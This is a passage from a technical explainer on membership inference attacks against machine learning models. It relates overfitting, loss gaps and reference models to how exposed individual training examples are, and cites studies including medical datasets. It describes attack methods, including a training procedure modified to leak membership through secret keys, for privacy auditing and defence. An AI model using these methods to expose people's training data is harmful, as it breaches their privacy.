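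Real networks overfit to very different degrees. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* lists a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with an average loss of 0.005 on its training images and 1.683 on unseen ones. With well-matched reference models, the average loss gap for its training images would be about 1.68, compared with 0.15 for the same benchmark's ImageNet-100 network.

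The identity concerns averages over many training runs. A particular target may be a little better or worse than is typical for its method, which moves the average for non-members away from zero. An average also hides how the gap is distributed. A generalisation gap of 0.01 could mean a loss gap of 0.01 on every member, or a gap of 10 on one member in a thousand and nothing on the rest, which is how a network that generalises well can still expose a few examples. (Differential privacy, by contrast, limits the effect of every single example on the outcome of training.)

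### The same distance, but less spread

The raw loss reflects overfitting just as much as the loss gap does. The average raw loss on non-members minus the average raw loss on members is, by definition, the generalisation gap. Subtracting a reference loss can't change this expected difference, because a reference model that trained on neither group has the same expected loss on both.

Subtracting the reference loss changes the spread within each group, as in the model that estimates a mean. Overfitting pushes the groups apart, and calibration narrows each group unless the random differences between training runs outweigh the differences in difficulty between examples.

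### An attack that overfitting guarantees

A difference between two averages doesn't yet prove that an attacker can exploit it. Yeom and colleagues prove that one always can, provided that the loss never exceeds some bound $B$. Their attacker computes $\ell(\theta,z)/B$, which lies between 0 and 1, and calls the example a non-member with that probability. The attacker's advantage, which is the TPR minus the FPR, is then

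$$\begin{aligned}
\text{advantage}&=P(\text{calls it a non-member}\mid\text{non-member})-P(\text{calls it a non-member}\mid\text{member})\\
&=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\ell(\theta,z)}{B}\,\Big|\,\text{non-member}\right]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\ell(\theta,z)}{B}\,\Big|\,\text{member}\right]\\
&=\frac{\text{generalisation gap}}{B}
\end{aligned}$$

The usual loss for classifiers grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, but the theorem still applies to classifiers through a simpler loss, which is 0 when the model's label is correct and 1 when it isn't. Then $B=1$, and the attack becomes the gap attack, which classifies an example as a member whenever the target model labels it correctly. Its advantage is the accuracy gap, which is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on unseen data. Its balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half the accuracy gap.

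Watson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 target model correctly classified 94.6% of its training images and 74.0% of unseen images, so the predicted attack accuracy is (1 + 0.946 − 0.740)/2, or 60.3%. They measured 60.2% on a network trained with data augmentation.

| Dataset | Predicted from accuracies | Measured accuracy of gap attack |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.585 | 0.589 |
| Hepatitis | 0.564 | 0.561 |
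| Adult | 0.531 | 0.534 |
| MNIST | 0.501 | 0.506 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| CIFAR-100, augmented | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| ImageNet | 0.568 | 0.536 |

The paper does not label the two CIFAR accuracies as those of the augmented networks, but no other reading fits the numbers. On the CIFAR-10 network without augmentation, the gap attack was right 66.4% of the time, which implies an accuracy gap of about 33 points instead of 21.

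This is a weak test of the theorem, because the formula must hold exactly when the accuracies and the attack use the same model and examples. The mismatch on ImageNet is therefore not evidence against the theorem. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, sampling error is well under one point, so the ImageNet accuracies probably come from slightly different conditions than the attack.

The guarantee assumes that half the examples are members. Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*, work out what happens otherwise. If a share $q$ of the examples are members, an attacker can always achieve an accuracy of at least

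$$\max\{\,q,\ \ 1-q,\ \ q\,p_{\text{train}}+(1-q)(1-p_{\text{test}})\,\}$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the model's accuracies on training and unseen data. The three terms correspond to calling everything a member, calling nothing a member, and the gap attack. Bentley and colleagues also prove that nobody can do better who knows only these three quantities and whether the model classified the example correctly. With the accuracies of the CIFAR-10 network above, the gap attack beats a constant answer only when members make up between 44% and 83% of the examples. In the city where 1% of people are in the clinic's training set, an attacker with nothing but an accuracy gap of this size would maximise accuracy by calling nobody a member.

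### Gaussian errors

For regression models, which predict a number, Yeom and colleagues derive the advantage of a more sensible attack. They assume that the model's errors follow a Gaussian distribution around zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on members and a larger $\sigma_D$ on non-members. The attacker knows both values and calls an example a member if its error is likelier under the members' distribution. This amounts to a global threshold on the size of the error. With $r=\sigma_D/\sigma_S$ as the measure of overfitting, the advantage is

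$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(r\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right)-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right)$$

Here erf is the error function, and $\operatorname{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$ is the probability that a Gaussian variable falls within $x$ standard deviations of its mean. The advantage is zero without overfitting and approaches one as $r$ grows.

When $r=2$, errors on unseen data are typically twice as large as errors on training data, and the attacker's threshold is 1.36 times $\sigma_S$. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors below this threshold. The attacker's advantage is therefore 0.323, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 66%.

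The same assumptions help explain why global thresholds fail at low false positive rates. With $r=2$, the members' density is never more than twice the non-members' density, even at an error of zero. So the TPR is at most twice the FPR at any threshold. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack can find at most 0.2% of members, even though the model overfits badly enough to give the attack 66% accuracy.

An attacker who knows only $\sigma_S$, which model owners often publish, can use it as the threshold. For $r=2$, this lowers the advantage only slightly, to 0.30.

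### How a small accuracy gap can hide a large gap in loss

The best attack does at least as well as the accuracy gap implies, and it can do better. Accuracy records only whether the model's top label is right, while the loss also depends on how much probability the correct label gets. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every member and 0.60 on every non-member. It is always right, so its accuracy gap is zero and the gap attack is useless. But its loss is 0.01 on members and 0.51 on non-members, so a global loss threshold between those values separates the two groups perfectly.

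Bentley and colleagues' comparison with the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in practice. On MNIST, the accuracy gap predicts a precision of 0.515, and the attack reached 0.517. On Purchase, a set of shopping records, the prediction was 0.504 and the attack reached 0.505 when the records were sorted into two classes. With a hundred classes, the prediction was 0.603 and the attack reached 0.935. A model of people's location records had almost the same accuracy gap as the hundred-class model (33 points against 34), but the attack on it had a precision of only 0.678. The attack uses all the output probabilities, and with a hundred classes these evidently contain much information that accuracy doesn't capture.

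The generalisation gap in loss is a more direct measure, but it doesn't rank models reliably either. In the full-pipeline benchmark, a small four-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 had an accuracy gap of 16.2 points and a loss gap of 0.90. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100 had a slightly larger accuracy gap, 18.5 points, but a loss gap of only 0.25.

| Attack | Accuracy on four-layer network | Accuracy on fine-tuned ResNet-50 |
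|---|---|---|
| Per-class thresholds (modified entropy) | 65.2% | 58.2% |
| LiRA | 63.7% | 59.9% |
| RMIA | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Quantile attack | 62.3% | 72.6% |

The per-class thresholds use a score close to the loss, and for them the gap in loss gives the right order where the accuracy gap gives the wrong one. But the quantile attack, which uses other data to predict a separate threshold for each example, did much better on the fine-tuned network. That network's average loss was 0.0006 on members and 0.25 on non-members. Perhaps the differences between easy and hard images obscure a gap of this size until the attacker corrects for them. How easily an attacker can tell members from non-members depends on the spread remaining in the score as well as the distance between the averages.

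A model can leak membership even with hardly any generalisation gap, if someone designs it to. Yeom and colleagues modified the training procedure to add three extra examples for each training example, generated from it with secret keys. An attacker who has the keys can regenerate the extra examples and check whether the model gives the planted answers. In large enough networks, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST and both CIFAR datasets, although the accuracy gap on MNIST was below two points. The modification lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 4.7 points. An auditor who looked only at the loss on the original examples could easily miss the leak.

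### Experiments with more and less overfitting

Most experiments that deliberately vary overfitting, including those by Yeom and colleagues, test the global loss threshold or related methods rather than the loss gap. Yeom and colleagues trained linear models and decision trees on three datasets: gene activity in rats' eyes, the warfarin doses of 4,819 patients, and Netflix users' ratings of a film. They varied overfitting through regularisation and model structure, and averaged each result over 100 random splits of the data.

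When the attacker knew both error sizes, the measured advantage followed the Gaussian formula. When the attacker knew only $\sigma_S$, the attack did much better than the formula for that case predicts, and sometimes better than with both values. This happened because members' errors had a much higher peak at zero than a Gaussian has, so a tighter threshold often worked better. Yeom and colleagues also trained image classifiers of eight sizes on MNIST and the CIFAR datasets, using the average training loss as the threshold. The advantage matched the formula less closely there, which is unsurprising because a classifier's loss is not a Gaussian error, but it still followed the general trend.

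**Training set size.** Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish trucks from boats in CIFAR-10, using image features from an existing network. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds. Half of the images in each pool were members.

| Images in pool | Accuracy gap (points) | Gap attack | Global loss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.1 | 52.1% | 54.4% |
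| 1,000 | 2.8 | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| 4,000 | 2.1 | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| 6,000 | 1.5 | 50.7% | 51.0% |

Training on fifteen times as much data removed most of the attacker's already small advantage. The gap attack's success follows the accuracy gap exactly, including the slight rise at 4,000 images, while the success of the global loss threshold attack falls steadily.

Watson and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment for the loss gap, training CIFAR-10 networks on sets of different sizes. Smaller training sets gave higher AUC and accuracy for the loss gap, the global loss threshold and the gap attack. This is the most direct evidence that overfitting strengthens the loss gap as an attack, as expected from the identity.

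Data augmentation, such as randomly flipping and cropping each training image, gives a network less opportunity to fit any exact image. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained two large networks on half of ImageNet, with three degrees of augmentation, and tested the gap attack and a global loss threshold on them.

| Augmentation | ResNet-101, gap attack | ResNet-101, global loss threshold | VGG16, gap attack | VGG16, global loss threshold |
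|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 90.8% |
| Flips and small crops | 69.5% | 77.4% | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| Flips and full crops | 65.4% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 64.3% |

Without augmentation, an attacker who uses the loss gains 13 or 14 points over one who only checks whether the model's prediction is correct. With the strongest augmentation, this advantage falls to 2.6 points for ResNet-101 and half a point for VGG16. So augmentation narrowed the accuracy gap, but it did even more to remove the differences in confidence that accuracy doesn't measure.

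Augmentation weakened the loss gap less in Watson and colleagues' experiments on smaller images. The table gives the AUC without augmentation, then with it.

| Dataset | Loss alone | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 → 0.603 | 0.731 → 0.690 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 → 0.812 | 0.903 → 0.844 |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation removed about 40% of the raw loss's advantage over guessing, but less than 20% of the loss gap's advantage. Calibration lowered the attack's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network trained without augmentation, but raised it from 60.9% to 62.6% on the one trained with it. On CIFAR-100 with augmentation, calibration still lowered accuracy, from 78.5% to 76.5%. Calibration may help more with augmentation because augmentation keeps the loss on members from collapsing to zero. Members then differ in difficulty much as non-members do, which leaves more variation for the references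 to correct. Testing only the global threshold on an augmented model may therefore overestimate how much protection augmentation has given.

The full-pipeline benchmark varied several other conditions and tested attacks including per-class thresholds, LiRA and RMIA, but not the plain loss gap. Its baseline CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 had an accuracy gap of 37.6 points. Grouping the same images into broader classes reduced that gap to 25.4 points, and the accuracy of the best per-class thresholds fell from 82.0% to 74.7%. Giving 10% of the training images a wrong label instead increased the gap to 50.5 points, and the same attack rose to 87.5%, while RMIA rose from 75.3% to 80.8%. Fitting wrong labels is a fairly pure form of overfitting, because a network can do it only by memorising them.

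Attack accuracy also rose as training went on. The generalisation gap in loss was 0.25 after 10 passes through the data, 1.26 after 100 and 1.68 after 200. Across all these settings, attacks generally became more accurate as the accuracy gap grew. But changing the labels, the architecture or the length of training changes other things about a model besides its generalisation gap, so we can't tell from this trend which of those changes helps the attacker.

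### When the correlation reverses

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, show that such a trend can be misleading. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of parameters and ran the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues on them. Across all the networks, the attack tended to be more accurate when the accuracy gap was larger. But the networks fell into two clusters by size and architecture, and within each cluster the attack tended to be less accurate when the gap was larger.

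They argue that the number of parameters affects both the accuracy gap and the attack, so neither trend alone shows the effect of overfitting, and they do not conclude that overfitting protects privacy. In a larger set of experiments, the attack's accuracy rose from about 0.50 at the smallest accuracy gap (0.007) to 0.97 at the largest (0.914), an apparent effect of 0.47. When they compared only networks with the same number of parameters, the estimated effect fell to 0.30, so about a third of the apparent effect was due to network size.

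For the full study, they trained networks of several architectures and widths on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each on 1,000 or 5,000 images. Half the experiment used cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the other half used squared error. An algorithm then searched for a graph of causes and effects, using the measurements and known facts about training, such as that an attack can't influence the model's accuracy. They used this graph to estimate how much each factor changes the accuracy of six attacks.

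| Attack | Factor | Effect, cross-entropy | Effect, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many shadow models | Accuracy gap | 0.30 | 0 |
| One shadow model, top three probabilities | Accuracy gap | 0.18 | 0 |
| Many shadow models | Training set size | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Many shadow models | Number of parameters | 0.15 | −0.005 |
| Global loss threshold | Generalisation gap in loss | 1.47 (not significant) | −0.67 |

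The accuracy gap clearly affects the shadow-model attacks on networks trained with cross-entropy, but has no effect for networks trained with squared error. More training data makes the many-shadow attack less accurate in both cases, which agrees with the experiments above.

The results for the global loss threshold are hard to interpret. Baluta and colleagues take the estimate of −0.67 as confirmation that the generalisation gap in loss drives the attack, because it differs from zero. But by their own explanation of the sign, a larger gap would make the attack less accurate, even though the gap and the attack's accuracy have a correlation of 0.98 in the same networks. The estimates depend on a linear model and on a graph that the search is not guaranteed to get right, so I would not rely much on this number.

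The objection does not affect the identity or the gap attack's lower bound, because neither depends on why a model overfits. One of the networks that Baluta and colleagues list had an accuracy gap of 0.914, and the shadow-model attack was right on 88.0% of the examples. An attacker who called every correctly classified example a member would have been right on 95.7%. A large accuracy gap guarantees that a good attack exists, but a particular attack can do worse than that, so its accuracy can fall while the gap rises.

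The accuracy gap cannot, however, serve as a stand-in for leakage. Baluta and colleagues found that, at least with cross-entropy, the many-shadow attack is influenced more strongly by how much outputs on unseen examples vary between networks trained on different samples. The estimated effect of this variation was 0.94, compared with 0.02 for the same variation on training examples. It is related to the instability that the replace-one definition measures, since in both cases the model's output depends heavily on which examples were in the training set.

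None of the six attacks subtracts a reference loss, so the evidence that overfitting widens the loss gap in practice still comes mainly from Watson and colleagues' experiments with training set size and augmentation. Because of the reversal within clusters, a developer who narrows the accuracy gap of a given architecture may or may not make its training data harder to detect, and can find out only by running the attack again.

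## Why some training examples are exposed in networks that generalise well

Suppose 1% of a network's members have a loss gap of 3 and the other 99% have no gap. The average gap for members equals the generalisation gap, so this network has a generalisation gap of 0.03, and most developers would say it generalises well. But a gap of 3 means that training on the example multiplied the probability of its correct label by about 20. An attacker who flags only gaps of that size can identify the whole 1%, provided that non-members rarely show such a gap by chance. Even with no false positives, the attack's balanced accuracy would be only 50.5%.

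Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting on average is sufficient for leakage, but this arithmetic shows that it isn't necessary. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks behave this way and which examples end up in the 1%.

### Records without neighbours

In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) attacked networks that were almost as accurate on test data as on training data. Their attack targets only a few unusual records.

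1. The attacker draws many training sets from their own data, each as large as the target's and none containing the record in question, and trains a reference model on each.
2. For every candidate record, the attacker joins the reference models' final-layer outputs into one long vector. Two records are neighbours if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.
3. The attacker counts the record's neighbours in their own data and estimates how many the target's training set contains. They keep the record only if the estimate is below 0.1. For the datasets in the paper, this means that the record has no neighbours at all in the attacker's data.
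4. The attacker queries the target on the record and works out what share of the reference losses, after smoothing, lies below the target's loss. This share is a p-value, and the attacker claims membership if it is below 0.01.

Step 4 uses the same losses as the loss gap, but it measures how far the target's loss falls into the lower tail of the reference losses instead of its distance from their average.

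Long and colleagues trained 100 target models for each dataset, and each record was in the training data of exactly 50 of them. The Cancer dataset contains cell measurements from breast tissue samples.

| | MNIST | Cancer | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test accuracy | 99%, 98% | 95%, 94% | 85%, 85% |
| Records selected | 16 of 20,000 | 5 of 200 | 13 of 20,000 |
| Members identified | 591 of 800 (73.88%) | 8 of 250 (3.2%) | 34 of 650 (5.23%) |
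| Non-members wrongly flagged | 42 of 800 | 1 of 250 | 12 of 650 |
| Precision | 93.36% | 88.89% | 73.91% |

The paper describes the MNIST result as a precision of 93.36% in 73.88% of the models, which is easy to misread. Each of the 16 selected images was in the training data of 50 models, so there were 800 cases of membership to find. The attack identified 591 of them, or 73.88%, and 93.36% of its 633 claims of membership were correct. Neither figure measures how well the attack works on the other 19,984 images.

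The MNIST result is strong. With a stricter cut-off of 0.0001, the attack still identified 195 of the 800 cases with no false positives. But the p-values are too small, since a cut-off of 0.01 should flag about 8 of the 800 non-members and it flagged 42. The Cancer and Adult results are much weaker. The Cancer figures are based on nine claims of membership. On the 13 Adult records, the older shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues did almost as well, with a precision of 66.67% and 4.92% of members found, though its precision on the MNIST images was only 50%.

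Training time made a large difference to the attack's success on MNIST. After a tenth of the training, the networks had accuracies of 97% on training images and 96% on test images, and the attack identified only 6% of the cases. After full training, the accuracy gap was still one point, but the attack identified 74%. The selected images differed, with 28 at the first stage and 16 at the second.

Long and colleagues also tried L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With a looser selection rule, it cut the number of selected images from 52 to one. The attack could still identify that image in some models, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how often. The figure is 34% in the text and either 54.8% or 4% in the table, depending on the strength of the penalty.

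### Unique influence

Long and colleagues explain their results by what they call unique influence. A record has a unique influence on a model if the model's outputs on some set of queries reliably reveal whether the record was in the training set. A strong influence doesn't help the attacker if other records could have produced it. The attack selects isolated records because a model trained on a near-copy of a record behaves much the same as one trained on the record itself, so the attacker can't tell which was in the training set.

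On this account, overfitting is a special case of a record's influence on the network. A network can pick up noise from an isolated record, but it can also learn something useful. Some of the exposed MNIST images are 8s written at odd angles, which may help the network recognise similar 8s in the test set. Better generalisation is no reason to expect this useful influence to disappear.

A record's influence may also show up in the model's outputs on other inputs. For one Adult record, the direct attack identified none of the 50 cases at a cut-off of 0.01. Long and colleagues then trained shadow models with the record included and searched for other inputs on which its inclusion nearly always raised the probability of the record's label. By combining the target's outputs on 15 such inputs, they identified 14% of the cases with no false positives. The result covers only one record, but it shows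 that a small loss gap doesn't rule out an influence on the model.

### Memorising one example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a definition of memorisation that applies to a single example. Let $S$ be the training set, $(x_i,y_i)$ one of its examples with its label, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without that example. Then

$$\text{mem}(i)=P_{\theta\sim S}\big[\theta(x_i)=y_i\big]-P_{\theta\sim S^{\setminus i}}\big[\theta(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

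where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. If 95% of training runs classify a photograph correctly when it is in the training set, and 10% do when it isn't, its memorisation is 0.85. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the value exceeds some fixed level, such as 0.5.

This is the expected loss gap when the loss is 0 or 1, as in the gap attack, and the reference models are trained on everything else in the target's training set. It is also the gap attack's advantage on this one example. Averaged over examples and training sets, memorisation equals the expected accuracy gap. In an actual attack, the loss gap compares one particular target with reference models trained on other data, and it includes changes in confidence that don't change the predicted label. An example can therefore have zero memorisation and still be exposed.

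A linear classifier shows why difficult examples have the larger gaps. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, worked out the effect of leaving one example out of a regularised logistic regression with two labels. Let $m$ be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. For Gaussian data, and in the limit of many examples and many parameters, their theorem amounts to

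$$m_{\text{with}}=m_{\text{without}}+c\,(1-p_{\text{with}})$$

where $p_{\text{with}}$ is the probability of the correct label after training on the example, and $c$ is a constant shared by all examples. If the model would have been right anyway, $1-p_{\text{with}}$ is close to zero and training on the example hardly moves it. Take $c=5$. An example with log-odds of 4 when left out has a loss gap of about 0.001. An example with log-odds of −3 when left out has a loss of 3.05 without training and 0.81 with it, a gap of 2.24.

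Feldman's main argument is that a network sometimes has to memorise in order to generalise well. The images in a class fall into subpopulations, such as birds seen through foliage, and many of these are so rare that the training set contains only one example. That example may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around one in $n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set, in which case similar images are likely to matter at test time. Or it may be a freak that will never recur. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the training method has to fit both. In Feldman's model,

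$$\text{expected error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of one-off examples misclassified})$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the $k$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a method that fails to fit those single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

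The argument holds only if nobody can predict the labels of the one-offs from the rest of the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists supporting experiments on images and text but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. Memorisation also does not show that an example was useful. Another survey, *SoK* (2023), points out that some memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example, and that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful rare one.

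### The members missing from the tail

If training mostly changes the losses of difficult examples, the effect should be visible in the distribution of losses. *The Tail Tells All* (Dodd, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in image classifiers with nine architectures, from 60,000 to 172 million parameters, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. Most losses were close to zero for both members and non-members, but non-members also had a long tail of high losses that was mostly missing for members.

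Dodd and colleagues then ran LiRA and examined the members it identified at an FPR of 0.1%. The target's loss on these examples was low, but the average loss of models trained without them was high, about where the tail of the non-members lies, so the loss gap was large. They conclude that training moved these examples from the tail to the low-loss region. They infer this from the comparison and did not follow individual examples through training, but it is hard to think of another explanation, since the two groups of models differ systematically only in whether they trained on the example.

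The missing tail also predicts how exposed a whole network is. Dodd and colleagues set a loss threshold that only 0.1% of members exceed and measured the share of non-members above it. This share accounted for 94.5% of the variation in LiRA's TPR across their networks, compared with 68.2% for the accuracy gap. In the language models they tested, the loss distributions were far more symmetrical and the measure did not work.

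Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with L2 regularisation and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. They then examined the training images that a loss-based attack identified at an FPR of 1%. Most of these images were at the edges of their classes in a two-dimensional map of the network's internal features. One showed a cat behind a red net, and a method for finding influential pixels highlighted the net.

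This fits the other findings, but it is weaker evidence about well-generalised networks than the title suggests. The network classified 99.85% of its training images and 91.78% of test images correctly, so the gap attack alone would have an advantage of 8 points, about half of the 15.4 that Khalil and colleagues measured. Their attack also uses only the target's loss. Carlini and colleagues found that, on a similar network, the lowest losses were no evidence of membership, so the images this attack singles out may not have the largest loss gaps.

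### Patients in seven clinical datasets

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured each patient's exposure. They used seven datasets, two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, photographs of skin conditions, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 target models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given record and about 100 had not.

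They converted each model's confidence in the correct label to log-odds and compared the two groups of models. If $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for models that trained on the record, and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ those for the rest, the AUC for this record is

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

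where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. This is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. When both groups have the same spread, an AUC of 0.95 requires means about 2.3 standard deviations apart. A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because an attacker needs only one record to succeed.

The main models were small, with about 1.5 million parameters. Knolle and colleagues used weight decay and, for the images, data augmentation, and they kept the version of each model that did best on unseen data. Measured across all records, the attacks did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a few patients for whom the attack was highly successful. Taking each patient's highest score tends to give higher values to patients with many records, but chance can't explain values near 1, since the standard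 error for an unexposed record is only about 0.04.

To find out who was most exposed, they compared the 1% of records with the highest AUC with the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Group | Frequency in the most exposed 1%, relative to the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency records | Patients insured through Medicaid | +126% |
| Emergency records | Black patients | +31% |
| Emergency records | Patients with cancer | +18% |
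| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of cancer (BI-RADS-4) | +1,179% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% |

Mammograms with suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset, even though the models were trained to predict breast density and never received tumour labels. These figures describe only the most exposed 1% of records, so they don't mean that a typical Medicaid patient was easy to identify. Groups that made up less than a fifth of a dataset were most often over-represented, as expected if exposure comes from having few neighbours. But the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so rarity within these categories explains at most part of the exposure.

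Exposure also rose with more capable models. The skin photograph dataset doesn't identify patients, so Knolle and colleagues treated each image as a separate person. The share of images with an AUC of at least 0.95 changed as follows.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share with AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 (small convolutional network) | 64 × 64 | 0 |
| WRN-40-4 (larger convolutional network) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
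| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The dataset has 16,523 images, so one in 10,000 is only one or two images, and one in ten is more than 1,600. Model capacity, the paper's explanation for the increase, cannot explain the hundredfold jump between the last two rows, because those models have the same architecture and nearly the same number of parameters. The most obvious explanation is the sharper images, which contain more detail to memorise. The last model had also been pre-trained on 14 million natural images.

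Knolle and colleagues cite Feldman's theory and conclude that a trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Their results on one of the chest X-ray collections complicate this conclusion. Exposure increased with model size there too, but the transformers diagnosed less well than the convolutional networks, so the additional exposure did not come with better accuracy.

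These per-record figures come from auditors who trained hundreds of models and knew who was in each training set. Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using a single existing reference model, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, but the members and non-members came from different hospitals. A model may well be more confident on images from the hospital that supplied its training data, even images it wasn't trained on, so some of this success may be due to the hospital rather than membership.

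Training with differential privacy lowered the exposure of the most vulnerable patients. At the strictest setting, $\epsilon=1$, the attack's AUC for some patients was still above the limit implied by the guarantee. The guarantee covered single records, and these patients had contributed several. Protecting them fully would require a guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together.

### Can more parameters raise exposure by themselves?

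*Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proves that they can in one simple case. The model is a linear regression with more parameters, $p$, than training examples, $n$. The data are Gaussian, the outcomes include random noise, and training picks the smallest coefficients that fit every training example exactly. The attacker knows the data distribution and the training method and sees the model's prediction, but not the true outcome or the loss. Seeing the loss would make the attack trivial, because every training example has a loss of exactly zero.

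The prediction for a member equals its recorded outcome, noise included, so members' predictions vary as much as outcomes do. Predictions for non-members shrink towards zero as the model gains parameters. When the data have far more features than the model uses, the paper's formulas reduce to

$$\frac{\text{variance of predictions for non-members}}{\text{variance of predictions for members}}\approx\frac{1}{p/n-1}$$

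At $p=2n$ the two variances are equal, so the attacker learns nothing. With more parameters, a prediction far from zero suggests that the example is a member. The best attack has an advantage of about 0.17 at $p=3n$, 0.50 at $p=11n$ and 0.80 at $p=101n$, and this advantage approaches 1 as $p/n$ grows.

The result is an average over examples and assumes an attacker who knows both distributions perfectly. The regression is also a poor model of a network that generalises well. In the cases the paper plots, the noise is as large as the signal, and by the paper's error formula the regression never predicts better than always answering zero. Simulations with three more complex models, one of them nonlinear, showed the same rise in exposure, but the paper presents the extension to deep networks as speculation.

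Regularisation can reverse the effect. In the linear regression, penalising large coefficients made members easier to detect, because it shrank predictions for non-members more than for members. But in the later paper on logistic regression, Tan and colleagues found that larger models with suitable regularisation could be more accurate and less exposed than smaller ones. They saw the same in neural networks when they stopped training early. However, they attacked the networks using a single loss threshold for all examples, so the experiments don't show whether stopping early also protects the rare examples that only a comparison with reference models would reveal.

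## How the choice of reference models biases the score

The loss gap isolates the effect of training on an example only if the reference models behave as the target would have without that example. The references should be trained on about as many examples as the target, drawn from the same population, with the same architecture and training settings. An attacker can rarely match all of these conditions because developers seldom publish their training details.

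Write $\text{gap}^*(z)$ for the gap that well-matched references would give on an example $z$. Mismatched references give

$$\text{gap}(z)=\text{gap}^*(z)+b(z)$$

where the bias $b(z)$ is the amount by which their average loss on $z$ exceeds that of well-matched references. If $b$ is the same for every example, all the scores move together, and the attacker only has to move the threshold by the same amount. The AUC and the TPR at a given FPR stay the same. If $b$ varies between examples, it changes their ranking, and no single threshold can repair that.

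### Less data and less training

In the simple model that estimates a mean in 2,000 dimensions, the bias from having less data happens to be equal for all points. A reference estimate made from $m$ points has an expected loss on any other point $z$ of

$$\tfrac12\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2+\frac{2000}{2m}$$

The second term does not depend on $z$. If the target uses 100 points and the references only 50, this term is 20 for the references instead of 10. The average gap rises from 20 to 30 for members and from 0 to 10 for non-members. A threshold of 20 now separates members from non-members as well as a threshold of 10 did before, apart from some extra noise that averaging over many references removes.

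When a reference image classifier is trained on half as much data as the target, its loss tends to rise more on hard images than on easy ones. The loss might rise from 0.002 to 0.01 on an airliner against a clear sky, but from 3 to 4 on a truck half hidden by a tree. Even if the target never trained on the truck, the reference model's loss on it is then about 1 higher than the target's, so the truck ranks above every training image with a smaller gap. Cutting the reference model's training short has much the same effect, although stopping only slightly early can lower some losses, because a network that trains for a long time becomes overconfident in its mistakes.

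Watson and colleagues varied the amount of reference data on CIFAR-10, using reference models that started as copies of the target and were trained further on other images. Adding more data or more reference models raised the AUC and accuracy of the loss gap. Using ten reference models instead of one raised the AUC by up to 0.05.

### Groups missing from the reference data

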